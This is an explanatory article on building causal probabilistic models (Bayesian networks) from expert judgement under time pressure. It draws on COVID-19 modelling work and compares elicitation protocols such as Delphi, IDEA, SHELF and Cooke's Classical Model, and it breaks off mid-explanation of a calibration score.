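# Eliciting expert knowledge to build causal probabilistic models under time pressure: methods, biases and validation

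## What is a causal probabilistic model, and why build one from expert judgement?

A causal probabilistic model is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to it. A doctor can use one to work out how likely a disease is, given the symptoms and test results so far, and to predict what a treatment would do. Analysts have built such models for medicine, environmental risk, cyber security and counter-terrorism. The underlying mathematical structure is the Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in the late 1980s.

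Ideally, a modeller estimates the probabilities from a large body of records. In the first months of a new disease there are no such records, but hospitals and governments still have to make decisions. The modeller then asks experts what causes what, and how strongly.

### Variables, arrows and tables

Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, define a Bayesian network as a set of variables joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable has several possible states. An arrow runs from a parent to a child, and every child has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only one row, called the prior, which gives the probability of each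 state before any evidence comes in.

Take an invented case: a new infection in a town, and a swab test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. There are two variables, Infection and Test, and one arrow from Infection to Test. Suppose that 10% of the people who come for a swab carry the infection. The test's sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, is 70%. Its specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, is 95%. The table for Test then looks like this:

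| Infection | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 30% |
| No | 5% | 95% |

The prior and these two rows are the whole model. The probability of any complete combination of states is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The probability of infected and positive is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, infected and negative is 0.03, uninfected and positive is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and uninfected and negative is 0.855.

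Positive results make up 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115 of all cases, and infected people with positive results make up 0.07 of all cases, so P(infected | positive) = 0.07 / 0.115, or about 61%. After a negative result, the probability of infection is 0.03 / 0.885, or about 3%. The probability after a positive result is much lower than the roughly 95% readers often expect because uninfected people outnumber infected people nine to one, so even a 5% error rate among them produces many false positives.

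The town is made up, but the accuracy figures are those Watson, Whiting and Brush used in *Interpreting a covid-19 test result* (May 2020) to illustrate swab tests for COVID-19. They calculated that a positive result raises the chance of infection from 5% to 42%, or from 15% to 71%. The 61% for a starting chance of 10% lies between these, as it should.

With two variables, the calculation can be done by hand. In larger networks, the user enters whatever is known about any variable, and standard software updates the probabilities of all the others, from causes to effects or from effects to causes. The ban on loops is a limitation, because real systems are full of feedback. Modellers can represent feedback by repeating the variables at successive points in time, so that inflammation today can influence the lungs tomorrow and the lungs can influence inflammation the day after.

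Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Suppose the same person takes a second swab and it is also negative. If the second test is another child of Infection, with no arrow between the two tests, the modeller is assuming that their errors are independent, and the probability of infection drops from about 3% to about 1%. But the virus may be deep in this patient's lungs, where a nasal swab would miss it every time. In one study of 205 patients that Watson and colleagues cite, sensitivity was 93% for fluid washed out of the lungs, 63% for nasal swabs and 32% for throat swabs. If the swabs are missing the virus for this reason, the second negative adds almost nothing, and the diagram needs another variable, for where the virus is, as a second parent of both tests. Each added parent multiplies the number of rows in the table, so large tables soon become a problem.

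### Seeing and doing

The arithmetic so far does not depend on the arrow representing causation. A modeller could draw it backwards, from Test to Infection. The model would then specify that 11.5% of tests are positive, and that 61% of people who test positive and 3% of those who test negative are infected. The four combinations of infection and test result would have the same probabilities as before, so any question about what somebody has observed would have the same answer.

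The two versions give different predictions when somebody intervenes on a variable, which means setting its value from outside and overriding whatever normally determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking" the arrows that point into the variable. In the multiplication, one replaces that variable's own probability with certainty and leaves all the other tables alone. Suppose a clerk stamps "positive" on every form, whatever the laboratory found. If the arrow runs from Infection to Test, the stamp breaks it and the probability of infection stays at 10%. If the arrow is reversed, nothing points into Test, so no arrow is broken and the model absurdly predicts that stamping forms leaves 61% of the people infected.

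| Question | Infection → Test | Test → Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection when a positive result is observed | 61% | 61% |
| Chance of infection when a clerk makes every result positive | 10% | 61% |
| Chance of a positive test when everybody has been deliberately infected | 70% | 11.5% |

In Pearl's notation, P(infected | positive) is the probability of infection after seeing a positive result, and P(infected | do(positive)) is the probability of infection after forcing the result to be positive.

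Nobody would draw the arrow the wrong way in this case, but the direction is harder to get right when two things share a cause. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 10% to 90% and, separately, her chance of a migraine by the same amount. She has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she does not. A model with an arrow from bananas to migraines would fit those figures well, and would lead her to give up bananas. But if she decided whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, her chance of a migraine would be 26% either way, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency and does not cause migraines.

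This pattern is common in medical records because sicker people get more treatment. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, simulate people who choose their own aspirin dose and take more for worse headaches. In the simulated data, aspirin shortens headaches at every level of severity, but bigger doses still go with longer headaches, so someone who read that association as an effect would withhold a drug that works.

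Even plentiful observational data generally cannot determine which way the arrows in a causal model run, and this is the first reason for asking experts. If X, Y and Z form a chain of causes, the same probabilities also fit the reversed chain and a model in which Y causes both X and Z. For two yes-or-no variables such as Infection and Test, no amount of survey data would decide between the two directions unless the analyst made further assumptions. Experiments can decide it, and so, in many cases, can knowing which event came first. A laboratory technician can tell the direction because she knows how a swab test works.

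Specialists disagree about whether causal questions need their own notation. Pearl holds that they do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that ordinary probability is enough, provided one writes down a joint model of the world as observed and the world after the intervention. The disagreement matters less to someone building a model than it may seem, because either approach requires somebody to state what stays the same when the intervention happens. Data collected without the intervention do not contain that information.

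### The diagram and the numbers

Modellers use quite different methods to elicit a causal diagram from experts and to elicit the probabilities in its tables. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, describe a first stage of ordinary conversation about which variables matter and what influences what, and a second stage in which experts supply probabilities. They consider the second stage more burdensome because it requires many judgements, each may depend on several conditions at once, and people without training in probability find them unnatural. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, had also described building the diagram with experts as feasible and obtaining the probabilities as far harder.

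The diagram is useful even without the numbers. Epidemiologists draw causal diagrams to decide which variables a study must measure, and which common causes could mislead them as Cheryl's deficiency might have misled her. But decisions about a particular patient usually require the numbers. For example, the decision to let someone with a negative swab go back to work depends on whether the remaining risk is 3% or 30%, which the diagram alone cannot show.

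Calibration is how closely the probabilities an expert states match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated expert calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Overconfidence is giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for one's accuracy.

Overconfidence is a particular problem with probabilities close to 0% or 100%, according to Renooij, and small errors there can have large effects. If an expert put the specificity of the invented test at 99.5% instead of 95%, the probability of infection after a positive result would rise from 61% to 94%. Raising the sensitivity by the same four and a half points would raise it only to 62%. Researchers can eventually measure a test's specificity and catch the mistake. But nobody directly observes many of the variables in a disease model, such as whether some process is under way inside the lungs, so there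 may never be a frequency to compare with the expert's figure.

### Data, publications and experts

The content of a model can come from data, publications or experts, and most models combine them. The simplest way to use data is to take all records in which the parents have certain states and calculate the share with the child in each state. This requires enough records for every row of every table. If a hospital in the invented town swabs 100 people, about ten will be infected. Its estimate of sensitivity depends on those ten, so one more or one fewer positive result among them changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

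The method works well with enough records. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) uses as its test case a heart disease model built from 205,087 Spanish health assessments, which remained after almost a million were cleaned. These were enough to fill all the tables, but three specialists still revised the arrows that an algorithm had proposed.

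A modeller who has no records can turn to published research, but its results hardly ever match the probabilities a network requires, as Renooij points out. A paper may report how many intensive-care patients had a fever, when the modeller needs the chance that a patient with a fever will need intensive care. Even when a paper reports the right quantity, somebody has to decide how far to believe it. To arrive at the 70% sensitivity, for example, Watson and colleagues started from a systematic review that put sensitivity between 71% and 98%. The review counted a negative swab as an error only if a repeat swab came back positive, so it missed infected people who never had a second test. Watson and colleagues judged that the studies probably overstated sensitivity, so they took a figure at the bottom of the range. The 70% therefore rests partly on published findings and partly on the opinion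 of three people who knew the subject.

So modellers rely on expert judgement even when there is no emergency. Drury and colleagues cite a review of models for environmental risk assessment in which 18 of the 69 that named their sources used experts without any learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. In a similar review of ecosystem models, only 8 of 44 relied on data alone. These counts show that the practice is common, but not that the experts' numbers were right.

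Experts become the main source of knowledge when there are no data yet, nobody has worked out the mechanisms, and a decision is due regardless. All three conditions held for the Australian group that modelled COVID-19 as a disease in the first half of 2020. Nobody is an expert on a disease three months old, but the group argues in *Causal knowledge engineering* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2024) that much of what a modeller needs is knowledge about other things that carries over. For example, doctors already understood how clots form in the lungs and could use that to reason about clots in the new disease. This is a good answer for the parts of a disease that resemble older ones. Where the resemblance is in doubt, experts are guessing too, though with better background knowledge than the modeller.

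### What time pressure means

Time pressure makes this harder in three ways. The most obvious is the deadline. Careful procedures for questioning experts take a long time, and Drury and colleagues quote the British government's guidance on analysis as saying that "formal expert elicitation is costly in time and resource". Renooij advises keeping sessions to an hour, because the work tires the expert more than the interviewer. Even at five minutes per probability, a network that needs 300 probabilities would take 25 one-hour sessions with each expert.

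The evidence also changes while the model is being built. In early 2020, researchers were publishing on COVID-19 faster than anyone could read, much of it before peer review and some of it contradictory, so Mascaro and colleagues had to keep revising their models. The questions changed too, because it was unclear which decisions the models would serve or who would make them. A model built from experts' knowledge helps here because every variable and arrow has a stated meaning, so a modeller can usually see which few parts a new finding affects and leave the rest alone. For example, a better study of the invented swab test would change one table.

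Expertise is always scarce, and an emergency takes up the time of the people whose knowledge is most needed. Clinicians in many countries had little time to spare in 2020. The Australian modellers could find willing specialists largely because Australia had so few cases. For the same reason, as Mascaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper, many of those specialists had little direct experience of treating the disease, and they contributed by interpreting what others were reporting.

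## How is a causal diagram drawn up in a few weeks?

Between March and July 2020, modellers and doctors in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth drew a set of causal diagrams of COVID-19. Thirty-five medical specialists contributed a total of 126 hours in online meetings, about three and a half hours each. Mascaro and colleagues described the work in detail, including the parts they abandoned, so readers can see how the diagrams were made and where the method is weak.

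In Causal Knowledge Engineering, modellers first build a store of causal diagrams, each covering one part of the problem in more detail than any single decision would need. When someone later has a particular decision to make, and some data, the modellers take what they need from the store and build a smaller "application model".

### Starting without an application

Modellers usually decide what a model is for before they build it. The Australian group began by recording what doctors knew, while it was still unclear which decisions the model was likely to support. The group expected to get patient records later, and according to Mascaro and colleagues, it needed to record the limited causal knowledge before it could build anything useful.

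The group narrowed the subject to testing and diagnosis, the first stages of infection in the body, and the complications of severe disease. It left out the spread of the virus through the population because many other teams were already modelling that. It wrote a short statement of purpose, which was to help forecast how hospital patients would fare, monitor confirmed cases at home, and diagnose new ones. Participants went over this statement at the start of every workshop, and the modellers revised it as some uses proved infeasible. The modellers rejected mind maps and flow charts because these do not separate causes from associations, and the group wanted to know which treatments might stop an infection from becoming severe.

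### From a purpose to a starting template

One modeller, the modelling lead, has the final say on what goes into a diagram. An advisory expert, a specialist with enough time to answer the lead's regular questions, suggests other experts and reviews early drafts. A facilitator runs the group sessions. In the COVID-19 work, the facilitator was also a modeller and edited the diagram while the specialists talked. That group also had coordinators with some medical and some modelling knowledge, who searched the literature and helped the specialists and modellers understand each other.

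The modellers began with a top-level framework, a rough diagram of the whole problem. Such a diagram can also show what is out of scope. The April 2020 version, for example, had a box for epidemiology, which the group never meant to model. The other parts became submodels, each with its own experts. The four initial submodels covered the core mechanism, complications, the immune response and diagnosis, and none was kept in its original form.

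For each submodel, the modelling lead and the advisory expert choose the few essential variables. In the respiratory submodel, these were the virus entering the nose and throat, and the failure of several organs. Anything that does not help connect the two is out of scope. The number of steps to draw between them depends partly on where doctors could intervene. A single arrow from the virus to organ failure would not be wrong, and it might be enough if doctors could intervene only by keeping the virus out. If a drug might protect the air sacs, infection of the air sacs needs its own variable.

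The modellers then sketch a trial version from the literature and older models, in this case one of childhood pneumonia. They reduce this to the necessary parts to make the starting template, so the experts can correct a draft instead of drawing one from scratch.

Mascaro and colleagues recommend at least three experts for each submodel. Where four to six would be ideal, they advise approaching six to eight, since some will be unavailable or drop out. They found their own experts through colleagues, recommendations from existing participants, and a national mailing list for infectious disease physicians. Early on, they also sent out a survey of about a hundred questions, but many doctors struggled with it because the answers depended on context that the questions left out. The group then dropped long surveys and sent participants short background papers before each workshop.

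### Working inwards from both ends

A workshop lasted two hours, and 7 to 12 specialists attended all or part of it. The facilitator could not go through every possible arrow in that time. Twenty variables allow 380 arrows, which would take more than six hours at a minute each, and experts keep adding variables as they talk.

The group used the "reverse bow-tie" technique most. Ordinary bow-tie analysis comes from the study of risk. The analyst puts one event, such as a fire in a chemical plant, in the middle and traces its causes to the left and its consequences to the right, which gives the drawing the shape of a bow tie. In the reverse version, the facilitator fixes an event at each end, and the experts work forwards from the first and backwards from the last until the arrows meet.

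In the respiratory submodel, the forward chain starts with the virus infecting the lining of the air sacs, which causes inflammation that makes small blood vessels leak. The backward chain starts with organs failing from lack of oxygen, because the blood carries too little of it or the heart pumps too little blood. The two chains meet where fluid from the leaking vessels fills the air sacs and blocks the exchange of gases. The finished diagram has three routes, through stiffening of the lungs, poor gas exchange and blood clots. The specialists added the stiffening route because the other two could not account for everything they expected to happen.

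Within this frame, the facilitator usually took one variable at a time and asked for its direct causes and effects. Whenever the experts put a new variable between two others, the facilitator asked whether the diagram still needed the direct arrow between those two. Experts consistently took an arrow to mean that more of one variable leads to more of the other, although it strictly means only that changing the first changes the probabilities of the second. The modellers therefore renamed variables where they could, for example from "intravascular volume" to "reduced functional intravascular volume", so that the experts' reading would be correct.

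After each workshop the modellers discussed it for up to an hour, and they kept a recording and a transcript in case they later doubted what somebody had meant. They then met experts one to one, in 15 meetings that took up 20 of the 126 hours. These meetings let people explain their views at length, with less pressure to agree out of politeness. In eleven of the meetings, experts reviewed a diagram from a workshop, and ten of those reviews involved experts who had not helped to draw it.

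Once a diagram was stable, the modellers wrote its variable dictionary, which defines every variable, explains how its parents affect it and cites sources. Writing a dictionary can expose faults in the diagram, because a variable that nobody can define clearly may really be two variables. The modellers also looked for variables with suspiciously many parents. In the complications submodel, each organ's variable had so many that the modellers separated dysfunction, where an organ works badly, from outright failure. Finally, they put in rough probabilities to show experts how the model was meant to behave, and sent the result to everyone who had taken part.

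The modellers chose each week which workshop to hold next and invited people about two weeks ahead. At that pace, a few weeks was enough to take a submodel from a template to a diagram that most participants accepted. The follow-up meetings and the dictionary took longer, and the journal articles, which appeared in 2021 and 2023, took longer still.

Online meetings made much of this possible because specialists could join from work without travelling, and the group still prefers them. But Gallo, who worked at the US Forest Service on a watershed model built with expert groups, reports that explaining the model's results to experts for validation worked well only in person.

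### What became of the seven submodels

| Submodel | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | From infection to the first complications | Published 2023 |
| Complications | Spread of damage from the lungs to other organs | Published 2023 |
| Testing | What makes a swab test miss or detect the virus | Published 2021 |
| Vascular | Effects on the blood vessels | Experts approved it; main conclusions went into Respiratory |
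| Background | Factors affecting who becomes infected | Incomplete draft |
| Signs and symptoms | How infection at each site shows itself | Draft |
| Immune response | Local and body-wide immune reactions | Several rival drafts |

The testing submodel grew out of the diagnosis submodel, which the group otherwise dropped because laboratories soon had accurate tests. *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling* (Wu, Foley and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger model than the two-variable swab example in the previous section, with some thirty variables between a person's exposure to the virus and the laboratory's report. These include the days since symptoms began, the body site sampled, the type of swab and the transport conditions. With rough probabilities filled in, the model gives an infected older adult with symptoms a 96% chance of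 testing positive after a careful swab and good transport, and 89% after a poor swab and bad transport. Wu and colleagues write that the model needs validation with local data before anyone applies it, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size.

The immune submodel went worst. The modellers had prepared a template that ordered immune changes by time, and had checked it with one expert. In the workshop, its timing assumptions made it hard to place events correctly, and they abandoned it early in the session. The specialists disagreed widely about the key processes, and several of their hypotheses were plausible. For other parts of the disease, experts could settle such questions by comparison with other infections, but they could apply little from those infections to the immune response with any confidence. The group kept several versions, started later sessions from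 an almost empty diagram, and eventually put the work aside after concluding that diagnosis and prognosis might not need that much detail. In the published respiratory and complications diagrams, a single variable for the body's overall immune and inflammatory response replaces the disputed detail.

### What the experts' agreement is worth

Mascaro and colleagues report a high degree of consensus on everything except the immune system. Some of that consensus comes from how they handled disputes. They reduced the immune response to one variable. They also left out, as too speculative, the idea that some patients with dangerously low oxygen did not feel breathless because the virus had infected the nervous system and suppressed the urge to breathe. Experts were unsure whether the virus normally reaches the lungs by travelling down from the upper airway, directly, or through the blood, so the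 diagram includes all three routes. These choices were sensible and documented, but they allowed experts to approve the diagram without agreeing on the disputed questions.

The experts' judgements were also not independent. Many of them had little direct experience of the disease, so they relied largely on the same published literature. If six specialists accept an arrow because of the same early report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report. The modellers thought the experts knew enough to interpret the literature, but this expertise was a weaker guide to claims specific to the new virus, such as how it reaches the lungs.

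Checking the diagram against publications only partly solves this problem. The modellers often looked for sources after workshop participants had drawn the arrows, and Mascaro and colleagues warn that this carries a strong risk of confirmation bias, made worse by journals' tendency to publish positive findings. They have no good solution beyond documenting the sources so that outsiders can look for others that contradict them.

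A starting template might also produce agreement by anchoring the group to the first version they see. This probably did not happen much in the respiratory submodel, because experts thought COVID-19 so unlike earlier infections that they threw out most of the template. In some early workshops, only the start and end variables remained. The risk is greater when the template looks right. The complications submodel began from a simplified version of the respiratory one, so mistakes could easily have carried over. The new experts in the follow-up meetings were a useful check, but they saw the finished diagram before giving their opinion. Having a second panel draw its own diagram from scratch would be a stronger test.

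### Do separate groups draw the same diagram?

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, made a small comparison of this kind while studying whether online consultations, in which patients write to their general practice through a website, change how much people use hospitals. A group from a workshop of 20 patients, health workers, researchers, health service commissioners and company representatives listed the factors, such as age, that might affect both online consultation and hospital use and that a study would therefore have to account for. The research team made its own list from the literature.

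The workshop group named 9 common causes and the researchers named 13, with 7 on both lists. The workshop group left out the patient's gender, the reason for contacting the practice and the clinician's experience, among others. The researchers left out how well patients speak English and how comfortable they are with digital tools. The workshop allowed only an hour for small-group discussion, so the lists may differ because of limited time as much as different beliefs. Rodrigues and colleagues kept all 15 causes, which guards against omissions but does not show which list was right.

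The researchers had also planned to start with every pair of variables joined and have the participants justify removing each arrow, so that no arrow would be left out by oversight. Time ran out, so the researchers completed the arrows themselves and emailed the diagrams round for approval. A common danger of working quickly is that the result can look like the experts' own diagram when the modellers have drawn much of it. However, the participants drew their first version before seeing the researchers' version, which protected them from anchoring in a way that a starting template does not.

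Analysts who choose variables for a statistical model differ at least as much. *Let's DAG in*, an article on causal diagrams in behavioural ecology, cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied widely, some even in opposite directions, and a main reason was that the teams had included different variables. This evidence is indirect because the teams were not drawing diagrams, but choosing variables is also the first step in drawing one.

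Groups also seem to differ in how strong an influence must be before they draw it. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of 234 health studies, found that diagrams had 12 variables on average. Half of the diagrams had fewer than 46% of the possible arrows, and the range was 12% to 100%. The studies covered different subjects, which must explain some of the spread. But each missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another, so a diagram with only 12% of the possible arrows makes many such claims, while one with every arrow makes none.

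A team's diagram may not match its own members' beliefs. Juden, in *Formalising theories of change as Bayesian causal models and eliciting expert priors*, worked with the teams behind two aid programmes, one on farming and nutrition in India and one on poverty and disability in Uganda. Each team drew a diagram and stated where causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Members then gave probabilities for every combination of causes. The probabilities mostly agreed with the diagrams on whether a cause helps or hinders, but not on interactions. The Indian team's probabilities showed no interactions where the team had said to expect them, and some where it had not. The Ugandan programme had many components because they were supposed to reinforce one another, but its team's probabilities implied that they would not. The exercise cannot show whether the diagrams or the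 probabilities were closer to what people really thought. Experts who share a diagram can also disagree with one another about the probabilities. Chan, McShane and Ross, in *Uncertainty about uncertainty within a stakeholder group*, found that experts using one diagram of a water catchment usually disagreed most where causes pushed in opposite directions.

Outsiders can only sort out such differences if the people who drew the diagram explain their arrows, which they rarely do. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 diagrams. For 70% of them, the researchers gave no reasons for the arrows, and they reported involving experts for only 15%. The Australian dictionaries are unusually thorough by comparison, and they at least let a critic identify which arrow to dispute.

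### Loops, missing causes and false arrows

The Australian modellers knowingly left out feedback. Damaged lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic, and the acid may damage the lungs further. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary based on workshops for public health researchers, reports that participants drawing causal diagrams often suspect that influence runs both ways.

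To avoid loops, the modellers let each variable stand for the first time it becomes involved and drew only the direction that matters more for the outcome. For example, a weak heart deprives the tissues of oxygen, and a lack of oxygen weakens the heart. They drew only the arrow from low heart output to lack of oxygen in the tissues. A treatment that acted only on the lack of oxygen would therefore leave heart output unchanged in the model, though not necessarily in the patient. This simplification matters less at the start of an illness than over two weeks in intensive care, when loops have time to build up. The group therefore repeated variables at successive times in the application model it built later.

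The respiratory and complications diagrams also leave out the effects of age, existing illnesses and vaccination, apart from two background factors added as illustrations. These were known to affect the severity of the disease, but it was not known which variables they act on. Mascaro and colleagues argue that they would change the strength of the arrows and not their layout, so other researchers can add them later. That is reasonable for describing the disease, but it is a serious gap for anyone analysing patient records, because age could mislead them as Cheryl's potassium deficiency misled her about bananas. The modellers saw this on a small scale when they experimented with networks of up to six variables, starting with a single arrow between two variables and replacing it only with paths that fully accounted for it. The exercise led them to put age back as a direct cause of the patient's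 final state.

Some arrows are not causal. The specialists distinguished between a mismatch of air and blood flow in the lungs and "shunt", where blood passes through parts of the lung that receive no fresh air. Shunt is an extreme form of mismatch, so the two are linked by definition, and an arrow between them may give wrong answers about the effect of intervening on one. The modellers knew this but kept both because doctors treat them differently, using pressurised air for shunt and extra oxygen for mismatch.

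Nobody knows how many of the other arrows are reversed or represent only correlations, because finding out would require a correct diagram for comparison. Algorithms that search for causal structure in patient data can flag arrows that may be wrong. The group tried two of these algorithms late in the project, but typically on its application model, so the detailed diagrams have had little of this testing.

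### When the overhead is worth it

Other modellers went straight to an application, such as the models for judging whether a patient is infected in *Computing SARS-CoV-2 Infection Risk From Symptoms, Imaging, and Test Data* (December 2020). They chose signs that patients and clinicians could easily observe and used published figures for how common each symptom was, so they did not need to model what happens inside the lungs.

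Once hospitals had records, modellers could also build networks directly from them to predict deaths. *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients* (2026) reports a network that, given a random patient who died and a random survivor, assigns the higher risk to the one who died 95% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study had few patients, all from a single centre, so the figure may well be lower elsewhere.

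The Australian group used the complications diagram and a patient registry to build its own application model, which identifies hospital patients at risk of severe illness. This took 11 more meetings and another 85 hours of experts' time. Mascaro and colleagues describe the model's predictions as competitive with those of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and of a naive Bayes model, a network in which the outcome is the only parent of every sign. The group has not shown that the detailed diagrams improve prediction over these simpler models. The diagrams should be more useful for questions about treatment, which the simpler models cannot answer, but comparing predictions does not test that.

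Because the group started without an application, it also did considerable work on immunity and diagnosis that it mostly did not use. But this approach led to a published testing model that was not in the original plan, and to diagrams that other researchers can adapt.

Mascaro and colleagues do not recommend the method for every project, since the overhead may be too much for a small one. They suggest working directly on the application model when its purpose is sharply defined and the experts largely agree, or when a good existing model can be adapted. They think the method benefits people who need several models or keep returning to the same field, and they have since used the method for chest infections, cystic fibrosis and sepsis.

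## How are experts asked for probabilities, and how are their answers combined?

Once the experts have settled on a diagram, the modeller needs a number for every entry in its tables. For the invented swab test, one such number is the sensitivity. The modeller could ask a few doctors for it and average their replies, but this ignores how sure each doctor is, since one who says 70% may be nearly certain or may be guessing. If the doctors discuss the question first, the junior ones may repeat what the most senior one thinks, but without discussion they may answer different questions, because one has a careful hospital swab in mind and another a swab that patients take themselves.

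Structured expert elicitation follows a fixed, documented procedure, or protocol, to reduce these problems. The best-known protocols are Delphi, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), Cooke's Classical Model, and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In all four, experts first answer alone. The protocols differ mainly in whether the experts then talk to each other, and in whether the experts or a formula produces the final answer.

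The facilitator usually asks for a table entry as a count: "Of 100 infected people who take this swab, how many will test positive?" In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend counts because people misread them less often than probabilities. The facilitator also has to specify the kind of swab and the number of days since symptoms began, so that every expert estimates the same thing.

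### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi is the oldest of the four. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, the organisers send round an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. Because they never meet, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or defend an earlier figure in public. Originally the rounds went on until the experts roughly agreed, but there is no settled definition of agreement. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a comparison for the health economics society ISPOR, report that researchers have set the threshold anywhere from 51% to 80% of respondents.

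The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) includes a version of Delphi for probability distributions, in which the organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds and average the experts' distributions. The authority's first attempt to use it failed. According to O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the organisers emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood them.

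IDEA is a two-round Delphi with a discussion in the middle. It grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. For each quantity, the expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

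Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider why the value might be very low or very high before they give a best guess. Experts also choose their own confidence level, which Hemming and colleagues cite as a way to reduce overconfidence.

Because experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales their ranges to a common one, usually 80% or 90%. Suppose a doctor gives 50 as the lowest number of positive swabs, 80 as the highest and 70 as the best guess, and is 60% confident in that range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60. The lower distance grows from 20 to 30 and the upper from 10 to 15, so the range becomes 40 to 85. This method is rough and probably makes the range too narrow, because the right multiplier would be nearly 2 if the doctor's uncertainty followed a bell curve. Experts see the result and can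 change it in the next round.

An expert estimating the probability of a single event, such as one particular patient needing intensive care, gives a lowest, highest and best figure but no confidence level, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability that already expresses their confidence.

The analyst plots all the answers under code names and shows them to the group. The facilitator then asks what could make the value higher or lower. The experts compare evidence and sort out differences in how they read the question, but they do not try to agree. Each expert then answers again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

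Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but one much higher guess raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues picked this example to explain the method, so it does not show how much a discussion usually helps.

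### The Sheffield framework

In SHELF, the experts meet and agree on a single distribution. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the method at the University of Sheffield. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitations for clinical trials, found that more than half of the publications used some version of SHELF.

The organisers recruit about four to eight experts and compile a dossier of the evidence, which the experts can add to. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another participant. All the experts review the dossier before giving any numbers, so that they do not rely only on the studies they remember best. In IDEA, the organisers withhold such material until after the first round, because experts may fix on a figure they have just read.

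Each expert then privately writes down a lower and an upper limit beyond which the true value would be very surprising. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the value lies just outside those limits, and to widen the limits if they would believe it. Next, each expert gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then the quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. Software fits a curve to each expert's numbers.

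Some facilitators use the "roulette" method instead, in which experts place counters in a row of bins to show how likely each range of values is. Experts find this easy, but O'Hagan warns that they tend to spread the counters too evenly or arrange them in a pleasing shape.

The facilitator now reveals everybody's answers, and the experts explain their differences. O'Hagan does not expect them to end up agreeing, so the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all the answers and hearing the discussion. To stop the experts from haggling over a compromise median, the facilitator chooses three new values and asks what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each. The experts then check the fitted curve and change their judgements if it implies something they do not accept.

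O'Hagan describes a one-day workshop he led in 2014 for the British Department of Health, which wanted to know how rates of long-term illness would change by 2035. Five experts spent the morning on training and evidence, and produced three distributions during the day. For people aged 85 and over, the group put the probability of a rise of more than 4% at 0.2, although four of the five had individually put it at 0.25 or more. When O'Hagan questioned the figure, the experts gave reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down. O'Hagan concedes that a reader of the record will rightly wonder whether the judgement was defensible.

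SHELF also has a method for tables in which the child has three or more states. The experts judge each probability in a row separately, and the software fits a Dirichlet distribution, a joint distribution in which the probabilities always add up to 100%.

### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed testing experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5th percentile and a 5% chance of being above the 95th. Experts answer individually, and the analyst combines their answers using weights that depend on two scores.

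Good calibration questions are hard to find. One team that wanted forecasts of antibiotic resistance asked about the same resistance rates in earlier years. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer questions whose answers will be published soon, such as a figure in an official report due next month, because no expert can already know them. A new epidemic provides many such questions, since hospitals publish new figures every week. But an expert who predicts admissions well may know little about blood clots. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another.

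The **statistical-accuracy score** measures whether the truth falls where the expert expected. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bands, and a well-calibrated expert should find the truth in these bands in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the observed proportions, s, over N calibration questions. The difference between the two is the relative information:

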